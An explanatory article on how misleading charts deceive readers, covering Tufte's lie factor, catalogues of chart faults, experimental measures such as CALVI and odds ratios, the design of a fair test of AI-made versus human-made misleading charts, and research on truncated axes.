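# Do misleading charts made by AI deceive readers as often as those made by people?

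## How a chart can mislead without a false number

A misleading chart is drawn in a way that can lead readers to a conclusion its data do not support. Writers on statistics have collected examples at least since Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954), and since 2015 researchers have run experiments that measure how often people misread such charts. In most of those experiments, the researchers drew the charts themselves. AI models can now draw charts on request, including misleading ones, and they also produce faulty charts without being asked to. Do misleading charts drawn by AI models deceive readers as often as the charts in those experiments did?

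An AI's exact copy of a person's misleading chart would deceive readers as often as the original, as long as nobody told them who made it. The question is open because a model may choose different distortions from a person, put different text around them, or get the numbers wrong. Answering it requires understanding how a chart can mislead even when its numbers are correct.

### From numbers to shapes

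A chart turns each number into something visible, such as the position of a dot, the length of a bar, the angle of a pie slice, the area of a circle or the darkness of a colour. Designers call this encoding. *Visual Features* explains that encoding works because the visual system picks up such features quickly and without conscious effort.

People read some of these features more precisely than others, and design guidelines rank them accordingly. *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (McColeman, Yang and colleagues) traces that ranking to tasks in which people judged the ratio between two values. People judge area poorly. *Misinformed by Visualization* (Lo, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a law from psychophysics under which perceived size grows roughly as the true area raised to the power 0.7, so a circle with twice the area looks only about 1.6 times as large. Even a correctly drawn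 bubble chart therefore makes differences look smaller than they are.

Psychologists usually describe how people read a chart in two stages. Wijnker, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, call them looking and reading. While looking, people glance at heights, areas and slopes and form a preliminary conclusion, such as that a trend is going down. Those who are interested enough then read the titles, legends and numbers.

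In *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception*, Ciccione and Dehaene (2026) showed 20 adults scatterplots for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether the trend rose or fell. In their model, the brain first treats the cloud of dots as a single tilted object and only then interprets the tilt as a relation between two quantities.

According to *How People with Low and High Graph Literacy Process Health Graphs* (Okan, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2016), adults and children who have never used a graph can apply the rule that a higher bar means a larger quantity, but other features of a graph follow arbitrary conventions that readers have to learn. Eye-tracking studies summarised in *Misleading graphs in context* found that people with higher graph literacy, the ability to read and reason about charts as measured by a standard test, spend longer looking at the axis labels and the numbers along the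 scales.

Many misleaders work in the gap between the two stages. For example, one item in *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023), a test of how well people handle misleading charts, shows a line chart of a country's GDP per head. The marks on the vertical axis are evenly spaced but labelled 10K, 20K, 30K, then 31K, 32K, 33K, 35K, 37K and 40K. Test-takers are asked whether GDP grew faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008. The slope suggests that it did not, but the labels show a rise of about 20K in the first period and about 6K in the second.

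In practice, the order of the stages is less clear. Wijnker and colleagues had ten Dutch vocational students think aloud over a set of graphs, and almost all of them began with the title, the categories and the values, and mentioned the picture later or when prompted. This may be because they had to talk, and reading words aloud is easier than describing a shape. They had probably looked at the picture first, if only to find the words. *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (Rho, Rau and colleagues, 2024) describes fast perception and slow reasoning as interacting throughout. A safer claim is that readers take in the shape with almost no effort but need some attention to read the scale. Wijnker and colleagues doubt that the second stage often undoes the damage of the first, though one of their students said a difference looked large until he checked the numbers.

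### The lie factor

In 1983 Edward Tufte, in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, proposed a way to put a number on the distortion:

lie factor = size of the effect shown in the chart ÷ size of the effect in the data

A value of 1 means that the drawing is in proportion to the data. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces an extreme case, a bar chart of tax rates that aired on Fox News. One bar is 6 times as tall as the other, but the rate it shows is only 1.13 times as high.

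- Effect shown: (6 − 1) ÷ 1 = 500%
- Effect in the data: (1.13 − 1) ÷ 1 = 13%
- Lie factor: 500 ÷ 13, or about 38

The designer made the difference between the two rates look larger by starting the axis just under the lower rate. On the screen, the difference of 4.6 percentage points is five times the height of the short bar, so the short bar represents only about 0.9 of a point. The lower rate is about 35%, so some 34 points of it lie below the bottom edge of the chart.

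The same arithmetic holds for any two bars with a smaller value *a*, a larger value *b*, and an axis that starts at *c*. The effect shown is (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*a* − *c*), and the effect in the data is (*b* − *a*) ÷ *a*. The lie factor is the first divided by the second, which simplifies to *a* ÷ (*a* − *c*). It depends only on how much of the smaller bar the designer has cut away, not on the difference between the bars. Cutting half gives a lie factor of 2, and cutting nine tenths gives 10.

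Icons scaled in both height and width exaggerate differences even when the axis isn't cut. Wijnker and colleagues point out that an icon twice as tall as its neighbour covers four times the area. If the number it represents has only doubled, the chart shows a 100% increase as a 300% increase, a lie factor of 3.

Tufte's ratio suits bar charts, which show values by length, but it does not work for every chart. Line charts use position and angle, and several of the design writers whom Correll and colleagues review accept line charts that do not start at zero. Starting at zero can also mislead. A temperature chart that *National Review* tweeted began its axis at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which flattened decades of warming into a nearly level line. Lo and colleagues add that the ratio does not cover reversed axes, and that it counts as distorted both legitimate logarithmic scales and flat maps of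 the Earth, which cannot keep everything in proportion.

The lie factor measures distortion in the drawing, not its effect on readers. A factor of 38 does not mean that viewers thought the tax rise was 38 times larger than it was, since they may have read the labels. Only experiments can show how much a truncated axis affects readers' judgments.

### Misleaders and false charts

Ge and colleagues use the term "misleader" for a choice in building a chart that can lead readers to a conclusion the data do not support. Such a choice is still a misleader even if a given reader is not misled.

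A design misleader breaks a rule of chart drawing. The best-known case is a chart of gun deaths in Florida that Reuters published in 2014. Its vertical axis is upside down, so the rise in deaths after the state's 2005 "Stand Your Ground" law looks like a steep fall.

A reasoning misleader is a well-drawn chart used to support a claim that does not follow from it. Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, found a tweet that set US Covid case curves for July and August 2020 beside those for the same weeks of 2021. Cases were higher in 2021, and the tweet's author concluded that vaccination had failed. Both curves are accurate, but the chosen weeks leave out the sharp fall in cases during the initial vaccine rollout. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) identifies this kind of chart as one that breaks no drawing rule directly and deceives only in the context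 of a specific claim.

All of these charts are data-faithful, meaning that the underlying values are true, however distorted the design. A false chart uses invented numbers or has bars, lines or slices that do not match its numbers. PolicyViz's *10 Ways to Mislead with Data Visualization* (2023) shows a television graphic in which two snowmen represent seasonal snowfall of 7.1 inches in Milwaukee and 101.6 inches in Buffalo. The real ratio is 14 to 1, and the snowmen are far from matching it. *Black Hat Visualization* (Correll and Heer, 2017) reproduces a set of bars that have no connection to the values printed on them. AI systems also produce false charts built on invented data.

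How much careful reading helps depends on this distinction. A patient viewer can recover every true value from the Florida chart's axis and from the snowmen's labels, which are correct. Studying the axes in the vaccine tweet doesn't help, because the evidence that matters is not in the chart. If a chart's numbers are invented, there may be nothing in the chart to show it.

None of these definitions includes intent. Ge and colleagues prefer "misinformation" to "deception" because deception implies a purpose, and some charts mislead by accident. In 2020 the Georgia Department of Public Health published Covid case counts with the bars sorted from tallest to shortest, which put the dates out of order and gave the impression of a steady decline. Readers who missed the dates came away with the same false idea whether or not the sorting was meant to mislead. Lo and colleagues describe designers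 who had tried to avoid misleading anyone but were stuck with data in uneven age groups. The person who misleads with a chart is often not the person who made it. More than half of the charts that Lisnic and colleagues gathered were screenshots from news media, governments and data websites, and the people who posted them had reframed some to fit an argument. Leaving intent out also makes the definitions easier to apply to AI, since a model can produce the same reversed axis on instruction or by mistake, with the same effect on the reader.

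### Which charts people report

The broadest inventory of faults comes from Lo and colleagues. In February 2021 they collected 129,125 images from search engines and social media, mostly by searching for phrases such as "misleading chart", and added every thread from a Reddit forum devoted to ugly data graphics. They reviewed 6,500 of the images in random order and stopped when they had found no new kind of fault in the last 100 faulty charts. They found 1,143 charts with at least one fault and identified 74 kinds of fault in 12 categories, arranged by the stage of chart-making where the fault arises. A chart can be tagged with several faults.

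| Stage | Categories (number of tags) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Faulty data (152), manipulated statistics (110) | Selected dates |
| Design | Choice of axis (324), choice of chart (71), colour (64) | Truncated axis |
| Plotting | Missing parts (286), inconsistency (159), messy drawing (80) | Uneven tick marks |
| Perception | Visual illusion (198) | 3D effects |
| Interpretation | False links (28), slanted wording (28), hidden information (22) | A title that does not match the chart |

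Choice of axis is the most common category, with 324 tags, about a fifth of the total. Truncated axes account for 171 of these, nearly all on bar charts, and dual axes for another 78. Reversed axes are well known but appear only 19 times, and 11 of those are the Florida chart.

Lo and colleagues count confusion as well as distortion among the 74 issues in the table, so not every entry deceives readers. A chart with no title or legend, for example, mostly leaves its reader uninformed. *Is this chart lying to me?* kept 12 of the 74, choosing misleaders that distort the data, occur reasonably often, and can be spotted without expert knowledge or reference to a particular claim. The inventory also contains false charts, including 65 tags for values drawn out of scale.

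The bigger problem is that the inventory contains only charts that somebody had already noticed and complained about. It misses distortions that nobody spotted, and Lo and colleagues suspect that there are many. Lisnic and colleagues estimate that only 7% of the charts in the inventory are plotted faithfully but carry a misleading message. They instead collected 9,958 Covid charts from Twitter, whether or not anyone had objected to them. Among the posts that used a chart to argue for something, 84% contained a reasoning error. Design violations appeared in 11% of posts with such an error and in 13% of the rest.

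Misleading design choices may still do harm. Lisnic and colleagues judged each post by what its author wrote, so their count missed anyone who misread a reversed axis but didn't post about it.

### What counts as the baseline

Experts can disagree about whether a chart misleads. Lisnic and colleagues had four annotators rate 400 posts on a five-point scale from "not at all deceptive" to "extremely deceptive". Their agreement was 0.24 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the usual advice is to discard ratings with agreement below 0.667. The annotators had focused on different features, disagreed about design rules and brought their own views of the pandemic to the task.

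Evidence that a chart misleads has to come from readers' answers, but raw error rates are not enough, because people also misread good charts. Correll and Heer cite a Pew Research poll in which only 63% of Americans correctly interpreted a scatterplot. Suppose 45% of the same public misread a version with a reversed axis. The reversal would account for 8 of those percentage points, and ordinary difficulty with scatterplots for the other 37.

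The remedy is to compare the misleading chart with an honest counterpart, which shows the same data without the misleader and is presented with the same question. Rho and colleagues built four such pairs for each of 14 types of misleading graph. The baseline for a misleader is the extra error it causes compared with the honest counterpart, for given readers and a given question.

Whether a chart misleads depends on both the reader and the question. The uneven axis of the GDP chart should not mislead readers who are asked which year had the highest income, because the highest point is still the highest. It may badly mislead readers who are asked which period had faster growth, though less so those who habitually check the scale. A baseline from undergraduates comparing two bars therefore applies to a model's chart only to the extent that the readers and the question resemble those in the experiment.

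## How experiments measure whether readers are misled

Two experiments can report very different effects for the same distortion if they ask readers different kinds of question. For example, a bar chart might show that shop A sold 50 units and shop B sold 60, with an axis that starts at 40, so B's bar is twice as tall as A's. An experimenter could ask whether B sold at least twice as much as A, how many times as much it sold, or how big the difference looks on a scale from 1 to 7. A reader who glances at the axis may get the first question right and still answer 1.5 to the second, when the correct answer is 1.2. The third question has no right or wrong answer. Researchers have used all three kinds.

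### Accuracy drop and odds ratio

The accuracy drop is the share of correct answers with an honest chart minus the share with its misleading counterpart. For the 14 kinds of misleading chart that Rho and colleagues tested in matched pairs, accuracy averaged 89.4% on the honest charts and 48.6% on the misleading ones, a drop of 40.8 percentage points.

This measure is easy to understand and accounts for the errors readers make even with an honest chart, but it is a net figure. A drop of 30 points could mean that the misleader led 30 readers in 100 to the wrong answer, or that it led 35 to the wrong answer and 5 to the right one. A near miss counts the same as getting a trend backwards, and a lucky guess counts as understanding. The drop also cannot exceed the accuracy on the honest chart, so if only 40% of readers answer correctly from that chart, even a completely deceptive version can't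 lower accuracy by more than 40 points.

Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 and 60% means odds of 1.5. Researchers use odds because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for right-or-wrong answers, works in them and can allow for differences between people and between questions. The drawback is that one accuracy drop gives different odds ratios at different starting points. In these invented examples the drop is always 20 points:

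| Honest chart | Misleading chart | Odds ratio (misleading ÷ honest) | Fall in odds | Fall in number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 0.16 | 84% | 21% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.38 | 63% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.44 | 56% | 33% |

In the first row, the odds of a correct answer fall by 84%, but correct answers fall only from 95 to 75 in every 100, a 21% drop. Reporting that the chart made readers "84% less likely" to answer correctly would therefore overstate the effect fourfold. The worst row also differs between the last two columns. Dividing the misleading chart's odds by the honest chart's gives 0.16, while dividing the honest chart's by the misleading chart's gives 6.3, so we need to know which condition comes first to interpret an odds ratio.

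When nearly everyone answers correctly, the odds ratio reflects the increase in wrong answers more clearly than the drop in accuracy does. A fall from 99% to 95% correct is only 4 percentage points, but it means five times as many wrong answers, and the odds ratio (honest to misleading) is 5.2.

Some published work also confuses odds ratios with ratios of accuracies. Rho and colleagues report an overall odds ratio of 1.85 and interpret it as participants being 1.85 times less likely to answer accurately. But average accuracy was 89.4% for honest charts and 48.6% for misleading ones, which implies an odds ratio of about 9. The reported figure is close to the ratio of the two accuracies (89.4 ÷ 48.6 = 1.84). Comparing it with a true odds ratio from another experiment would make these charts look far less deceptive than they were, so the accuracies are safer to use.

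### Estimates and ratings

Experiments can measure how far off readers are by asking them for a number. The error is the difference between their estimate and the true value. Long and Kay (2024) trace this method to William Cleveland and Robert McGill, who had participants estimate the ratio between the lengths of two bars.

Marking each estimate right or wrong loses some of that detail. For their bar charts with truncated axes, Rho and colleagues calculated the answers a reader would give from the true values and from the bar heights, then set the pass mark at the geometric mean of the two. For the two shops, those answers are 1.2 and 2, so the pass mark is √(1.2 × 2), or about 1.55. A reader who answers 1.5 passes, despite judging a 20% difference to be 50%.

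Numerical error is an imperfect measure of whether a chart misled readers. Averaging signed errors lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out, while averaging absolute errors mixes the effect of deception with readers' ordinary difficulty with ratios. A reader can also calculate 60 ÷ 50 correctly from the labels and still feel that Shop B is far ahead.

Ratings of perceived severity are meant to measure how large a difference looks to a reader. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies of whether a truncated axis makes differences look larger, and 83.5% of participants showed the effect. That percentage doesn't measure how much larger the differences looked. If a participant counts as showing the effect whenever their average rating is higher for the truncated charts, about half would do so by chance even if truncation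 had no effect.

The main weakness of ratings is that they have no correct value. A difference of 10 units may deserve a 6 out of 7 if the units are deaths and a 2 if they are umbrellas. A higher rating for the truncated chart therefore shows that the design changed readers' impression, but not which impression was right.

### CALVI and the wrong answers that fit

Ge and colleagues built CALVI, the test that includes the GDP chart with the uneven axis, to find out why readers go wrong, which none of these measures shows. It covers 11 misleaders. Four involve scales: a jumbled order, an unsuitable range, uneven spacing and a reversed direction. The others are selected data, hidden uncertainty, improper aggregation, misleading annotations, missing data, raw counts where the question needs rates, and so many marks that they hide one another. The test applies these to nine chart types: line,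 bar, stacked bar, 100% stacked bar, pie, area and stacked area charts, scatterplots and shaded maps.

Not every misleader suits every type of chart. Ge and colleagues drafted 128 items and kept 52, which covered 35 of the 99 possible combinations of misleader and chart type. They invented the subject of every chart so that prior knowledge would not help, and left out misleaders that nobody could detect by looking at the chart.

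They then tried the test on 497 adults from Prolific, an online panel of paid participants. Each person answered 15 misleading items drawn at random from the 52, plus 15 normal items with well-made charts, which were the same for everyone. There was no time limit, and the average person took about 20 minutes. Mean accuracy was 39% on the misleading items and 80% on the normal ones. Individual scores ranged from 0 to 93% on the misleading items and from 27% to 100% on the normal ones. People who did well on one set tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.63).

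Each misleading item has at least one wrong answer that a reader misled by the chart would choose. In one item, a bar chart shows water bottle prices on an axis that runs from $34 to $40, and readers choose whether the price at Store A is 17%, 25%, 50% or 90% of the price at Store B. Only 90% is possible, because $34 is already 85% of $40, but the bar heights suggest a much smaller proportion.

The wrong-due-to-misleader score compares how often people pick such an answer with how often they would pick it by chance:

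score = share of wrong answers that match the misleader ÷ share expected if people chose among the wrong answers at random

Suppose 100 people answer a question with four options. Forty choose the right answer, 45 choose the answer that matches the misleader, and 15 choose one of the other two.

- Share of wrong answers that match: 45 ÷ 60 = 75%
- Share expected at random: 1 ÷ 3 = 33%
- Score: 75 ÷ 33.3 = 2.25

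A score above 1 suggests that the misleader led people towards a particular mistake. Ge and colleagues scored 49 items, and 40 of them were above 1. Two pie charts whose labels contradict their slices scored exactly 1 because every wrong answer on them matches the misleader. On the other seven items, people answered wrongly without being drawn to the expected error. After weighing the scores against ratings from five experts, Ge and colleagues removed four items, leaving a final bank of 45.

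The score does not account for how many people answered incorrectly. If 95 of the 100 readers had been right and 4 of the other 5 had chosen the misleader's answer, the score would have been 2.4, slightly higher than in the example above, even though the chart misled only 4 readers. A more useful measure of deception is the share of all readers who choose the misleader's answer, minus the share who choose it when shown the honest counterpart. The first share is 45% in the earlier example and 4% in this one. The second is unavailable for most CALVI items.

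Accuracy below chance is another sign that an item pulls readers towards a wrong answer. In *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations*, Verma and Fan (2025) gave US adults 230 items from five chart-reading tests, including CALVI. Accuracy was below chance on 36 of the items.

### Why 41 points is not a deception rate

The 41-point gap between average scores on normal items (80%) and misleading items (39%) does not mean that misleading charts fool 41% of people, because the two averages come from different charts and different questions. The test has 52 misleading items but only 15 normal ones. Most of the normal items are versions of misleading items with the misleader removed, but most misleading items have no honest counterpart in the test.

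Some misleading items also have a different kind of right answer, "cannot be inferred / inadequate information". One shows book prices from 1997 to 2012 and asks for the trend from 1960 to 2020. Another shows a map of total cases of an infection and asks which region had the most per 1,000 people. Cui, Ge and colleagues (2023), who built a shorter version of the test, noticed in *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* that when this option appears on a misleading item, it is very likely to be correct. Only four of the 15 normal items offer it as a wrong answer. People who take tests expect questions to have answers, and some who chose "increasing" for the book prices may have assumed that they had to rely on the chart alone. The test counts them as misled, but they might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently.

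The results also depend on which items a test includes. Ge and colleagues chose theirs to cover many combinations of misleader and chart, not to match how often readers see each one. The hardest misleaders were overcrowded plots, missing data and missing rates, and a test with more of those would have produced a wider gap. Rho and colleagues' average drop is almost the same as CALVI's gap, but only by coincidence. Their drops ranged from slightly below zero to 87 points depending on the kind of graph, so a different selection would have changed the average a lot.

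### Same readers or different readers

In a within-subject experiment, each person sees both misleading and honest charts, while in a between-subject experiment, separate groups see each kind. Rho and colleagues used a within-subject design in which 68 students each answered questions on all 112 charts. So did the study described in Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022), in which participants judged accurate and misleading bar charts in turn.

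Comparing each person's answers on honest and misleading charts removes differences in ability between people, which lets an experiment reach the same precision with fewer participants. But someone who has just seen the honest version of a chart may remember the answer, so Rho and colleagues put the two versions in different halves of the session. Spacing them out doesn't stop participants from learning that some charts are misleading, and their students saw 56 misleading charts in about 25 minutes.

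Cui and colleagues gave 30 people a version of CALVI with only misleading items and 29 people a version in which half the items were normal, then asked whether they had noticed anything. In the first group, 24 had noticed the misleading charts, and 16 of those said they became more careful or sceptical. In the second group, 19 had noticed, and 14 of those said they became more careful. The groups are small and the answers are self-reports, but mixing in normal charts evidently doesn't hide the purpose of such a test for long. Long within-subject experiments may therefore understate how often a single chart deceives someone who is not expecting it. A between-subject experiment with one chart per person avoids this problem but needs many more people.

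### Hurry, distraction and pay

Most experiments give readers one task. Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding a second in *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*. Participants looked at shaded maps of made-up animal sightings and judged whether more sightings were early or late in the day. On half the maps, the legend assigned darker colours to larger numbers, as people expect, and on the other half it assigned them to smaller numbers. One group only read the maps, while the other also watched a stream of phone messages and had to "like" any that mentioned a pet.

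When readers had unlimited time and no distracting messages, reversing the legend made no clear difference to accuracy. With the messages, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high for the expected legend as for the reversed one. In a second experiment, each map disappeared after 1.75 seconds. The extra drop in performance from combining distraction with an unexpected design appeared as missed answers rather than additional wrong ones, so an experimenter who counted only completed answers would not have seen it.

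A misleader that deceives few readers in a quiet experiment may deceive more of them on a phone. Hurry doesn't explain every error, though. Ge and colleagues judge that for about 20 of their items, readers have to think about how somebody made the chart as well as look at the right part of it.

Verma and Fan's results hint at how much test conditions matter. They limited people to 60 seconds per question and told them after each answer whether it was right. Accuracy across CALVI's 45 misleading and 15 normal items was 41%, compared with 28% for guessing. It would have been about 49% if their participants had done as well as those in Ge and colleagues' original study. The time limit could explain the difference, but people in the original study averaged only 36 seconds per question, and the two samples may have differed.

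Paid participants have reasons both to rush and to be careful. Kim and colleagues paid $2.25 for their first experiment however long it took, so the quickest participants earned the most per hour. But online panels record how often researchers approve a person's work, which gives participants a reason to be careful. Neither Kim's team nor Ge's varied the pay, so its net effect on how many people a chart misleads is unknown. Somebody scrolling past a chart outside an experiment has no approval record to protect and no question directing them to the part that matters.

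Researchers remove participants who seem inattentive, which can also remove people whom the chart deceived. Kim and colleagues excluded 28 of the 195 people in their first experiment for getting fewer than 50 of 80 answers right. This cutoff would exclude anyone who ignored the legend and always took darker to mean more, because that person would score exactly 40.

### What a fair comparison of human-made and AI-made charts requires

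A person and a model should each get the same data and the same brief, and readers should answer the same question about both charts. Matching charts by type is not enough, because most of what makes one chart question harder than another lies in details that broad labels don't capture. In Verma and Fan's analysis, chart type, task and source test together explained about 16% of the variation in difficulty between items, although about 91% of that variation was consistent from one half of the participants to the other.

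The human-made and AI-made misleading charts each also need a sound honest version for comparison, and the model's own attempt at one may not be good enough. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, participants praised the clarity of charts whose flaws they had not recognised, and they rarely checked the output. Suppose readers score 85% on a properly checked honest chart and 55% on a model's misleading one, a drop of 30 points. If the experimenter instead uses a flawed "honest" chart on which readers score 70%, the drop shrinks to 15 points and the model appears half as deceptive.

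The way researchers select charts can decide the result. Comparing a model's first attempts with the most notorious charts ever published would favour the model, and testing only its worst failures would favour people. Researchers should test everything each side produced, or a random sample of it, and report how often each misleader occurred. Suppose every chart contains one of two misleaders, and the first lowers readers' scores by 60 points and the second by 10, whoever draws the chart. A designer who uses the first in a fifth of charts lowers scores by 20 points on average, while a model that uses it in half lowers them by 35. The model misleads more people because it uses the more deceptive misleader more often.

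Charts that show false data need different scoring. If the answer key comes from the chart, a reader who accurately reads an invented number gets full marks despite having learned something false. The key must come from the true data, and where no true data exist, the experiment has to measure what readers believe instead.

Readers of AI-made and human-made charts should come from the same population and be randomly assigned the charts they see, because people who read normal charts well also tend to read misleading ones well. The titles and surrounding text should be the same unless the experiment is testing their effect, and so should the information about who made the chart. Time limits, pay, feedback and the proportion of misleading charts also need to match.

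Finally, the experiment has to be large. If each reader answers one question about one chart, and accuracy is near 50%, estimating the difference between two accuracy drops to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 1,540 readers for each of the four charts, or more than 6,000 people. If each reader instead saw one version of each of ten data sets, about 615 people would provide as many answers.

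## Truncated axes

A truncated axis starts above zero. It was the most common axis fault in Lo and colleagues' collection of bad charts. It is also harder to judge than most faults, because the labels can all be correct and some good charts need a truncated axis. In experiments, truncation reliably made differences look bigger but had much less effect on people's ability to read the numbers.

### What a higher baseline does to bars and lines

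Suppose a bar chart shows two values, 50 and 55. The second value is 10% larger than the first, and if the vertical axis starts at 0, its bar is also 10% taller. If the axis starts at 45, the bottom 45 units of each bar are cut off. The remaining bars are 5 and 10 units tall, so the second is twice as tall as the first.

Truncating the axis also makes a line joining the two values steeper. The chart stays the same size on the page, so the 15 units from 45 to 60 fill the space that 60 units filled before. Each unit is four times as tall, and the line climbs a third of the chart's height instead of a twelfth. The angles in this table are for a square chart with one value at each side.

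| Axis starts at | Visible bar heights | Ratio of heights | Gap as a share of chart height | Angle of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 55 | 1.1 | 8% | 5° |
| 25 | 25 and 30 | 1.2 | 14% | 8° |
| 45 | 5 and 10 | 2 | 33% | 18° |
| 49 | 1 and 6 | 6 | 45% | 24° |

Moving the baseline from 45 to 49 triples the ratio of the bars' heights but widens the gap between them only from 33% to 45% of the chart's height. As the baseline approaches 50, the ratio increases without limit, while the gap never exceeds half the chart's height. Truncating a bar chart therefore distorts the ratio of the heights as well as enlarging the gap, whereas a line chart has no bar heights to compare.

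Truncating an axis stretches every gap on a chart by the same factor, so the larger of two gaps stays larger. However, Long and Kay (2024) show algebraically in *To Cut or Not To Cut?* that truncation can change which of two percentage increases looks larger. Suppose a shop's March profit rose from 80 to 100 from one year to the next, and its April profit rose from 50 to 60. March had the larger percentage increase, 25% against 20%. If the axis starts at 40, the March bars are 40 and 60 units tall and the April bars are 10 and 20, so April's profit seems to have doubled while March's seems to have grown by half.

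The order flips once the baseline passes a certain point. If one month rises by *g* from a starting value of *a*, and another rises by a smaller amount *h* from *b*, the two increases look equal when the axis starts at

*t* = (*g* × *b* − *h* × *a*) ÷ (*g* − *h*)

For the shop, the two months' percentage increases look equal when the axis starts at (20 × 50 − 10 × 80) ÷ (20 − 10), or 20. Any baseline between 20 and 50 makes April look like the better month in percentage terms. Truncation can reverse the ranking only when the same month has both the larger gap and the larger percentage increase. If the month with the smaller gap already has the larger percentage increase, its starting value is lower, and truncation exaggerates its lead.

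### How big the difference looks

In three online experiments, Correll and colleagues measured how truncation affects perceived severity. In the first, 40 people each rated 48 plain charts, half bar charts and half line charts. The values rose or fell by 12.5% or 25%, and the axis started at 0%, 25% or 50%. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, either how different the first and last values were or how quickly the values were changing.

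Ratings rose with each increase in the baseline. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0% raised them by 0.36 points, about a tenth of the range of the 1-to-5 scale. This effect is modest, but it came from a mild truncation. Starting at 25% on an axis that ends at 100% makes each gap a third taller, whereas the baseline of 45 in the earlier example makes it four times as tall. Changing the wording of the question moved ratings by only 0.07 points.

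Participants correctly identified the direction of the change 98% of the time, since truncating an axis, unlike reversing it, doesn't make a rise look like a fall. Many also knew about truncation. In a graph literacy test after the ratings, 78% correctly answered the question about a truncated axis, and 45% mentioned the manipulated axes when asked about their strategy or anything odd they had noticed.

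The rating questions began with "subjectively", so participants who judged the chart by its look were following instructions. Their ratings don't show that they believed something false.

### Marks, lessons and expertise

To truncate a bar chart honestly, designers often add a mark to warn the reader. Correll and colleagues tested two such marks with 32 new participants. One was a break in the axis and the bars, and the other was a gradient that faded out the bottom of each bar to suggest it continued below the chart. Neither significantly reduced perceived severity. The overall comparison of the three designs was borderline significant (p = 0.05), so a larger experiment might find a small benefit. But neither mark changed the truncated heights of the visible bars, which people's ratings seem to have followed.

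Yang and colleagues found that the effect of truncation also persisted after they explained truncated axes to participants. Across their five studies, 83.5% of participants showed the effect, but some of them did so by chance. If everyone who was truly affected rated the truncated charts higher, and everyone else had an even chance of doing so, then about 67% of participants were truly affected and another 16.5% rated those charts higher by chance.

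In the same studies, graph literacy did not predict how strongly truncation affected someone. This is surprising, because people who read normal charts well also tend to do better on CALVI's misleading charts. One possible reason is that a skilled reader can work out the right answers to CALVI's questions from the labels, while a question about how big a difference looks has no right answer.

Yang and colleagues also compared PhD students in quantitative fields with those in the humanities. Truncation affected both groups, but the quantitative students were slightly more resistant when nobody had warned them about it. They may have already been checking the axis out of habit, in which case a warning would mainly help the humanities students.

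Readers can notice a truncated axis without allowing for it. Many of the Dutch vocational students whom Wijnker and colleagues interviewed saw that an axis did not start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. One student read out that the scale went from 250 to 550 in steps of 50, as if describing any other feature of the chart. Only a few pointed out that the difference between the bars did not match the difference between the values. Showing readers an accurate version of the chart may work better than a general lesson. Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues found that an accurate replacement graph was the most effective of four corrections for bar charts with manipulated axes.

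### What happens to the numbers

In Correll and colleagues' third experiment, severity ratings rose with truncation even when people had to read the scale. Before giving each rating, the 25 participants typed in the values of the first and last bars, which they couldn't estimate well without looking at the axis. The researchers had expected this step to weaken or remove the effect.

Participants' errors in estimating the size of the change were no larger on the more heavily truncated charts. They made larger errors on individual values when the axis started at 25%, but not when it started at 50%. This is probably because the halfway point is 75 on an axis from 50 to 100, which is easier to work with than 62.5, the halfway point on an axis from 25 to 100. Some participants complained specifically about the 25% axis.

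Long and Kay tested reading accuracy in more detail and did not ask for ratings. They analysed answers from 122 people, each of whom answered one type of question about 40 bar charts of monthly profits in 2020 and 2021. Some charts started at zero, some had a truncation that kept the visual order of the percentage changes, and others had a truncation that reversed it, as in the example of March and April.

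| Question | People | Truncation that keeps the order | Truncation that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which month has the larger gap? | 32 | No clear change | No clear change |
| How large is the gap? | 31 | No clear change | Error up by 0.6 units |
| Which month has the larger percentage change? | 29 | No clear change | Accuracy down by 12.5 points |
| What is the ratio between the two years? | 30 | Error up by 0.4 to 0.9 points, possibly by chance | Error up by 1 point, possibly by chance |

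People read gaps well, with 52% of their estimates of gap size exactly right. Truncation substantially reduced accuracy only when people compared percentage changes and the bars suggested the wrong month. The size of that drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 20 percentage points.

If everyone had relied only on the ratio of the bar heights, they would have chosen the wrong month on every chart in the reversed group, and accuracy would have fallen close to zero. Even a drop of 20 points would be small by comparison, so most people must have used something else. Few can have relied on picking the month with the larger gap, which was always the right answer on those charts, because people did about as well on charts where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. The rest presumably read values off the axis.

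Long and Kay take the errors in the last row of the table to mean that truncation probably pushes estimates of percentage change upwards. But they analysed absolute errors, which don't record whether an estimate was too high or too low, so their analysis can show that people became less accurate but not that they overestimated the change.

The conditions also favoured careful reading. Participants practised on four charts, saw the correct answers afterwards, and spent an average of 14 to 21 seconds on each question.

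### Why both sets of results can be right

The ratings and the accuracy scores measure different things. A reader asked for the gap between 50 and 55 can subtract one label from the other and get 5 wherever the axis starts. Whether 5 is a big difference depends on what the numbers measure, and on a chart with no context, the most obvious guide is the height of the gap on the page. Huff made the same point about truncated charts in 1954, in a passage that Correll and colleagues quote: "nothing has been falsified—except the impression that it gives."

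This would explain why typing in the values first doesn't eliminate the effect, and why graph literacy helps so little. It is still an interpretation, because only 25 of these participants, those in Correll and colleagues' third experiment, both estimated values and rated severity on the same charts.

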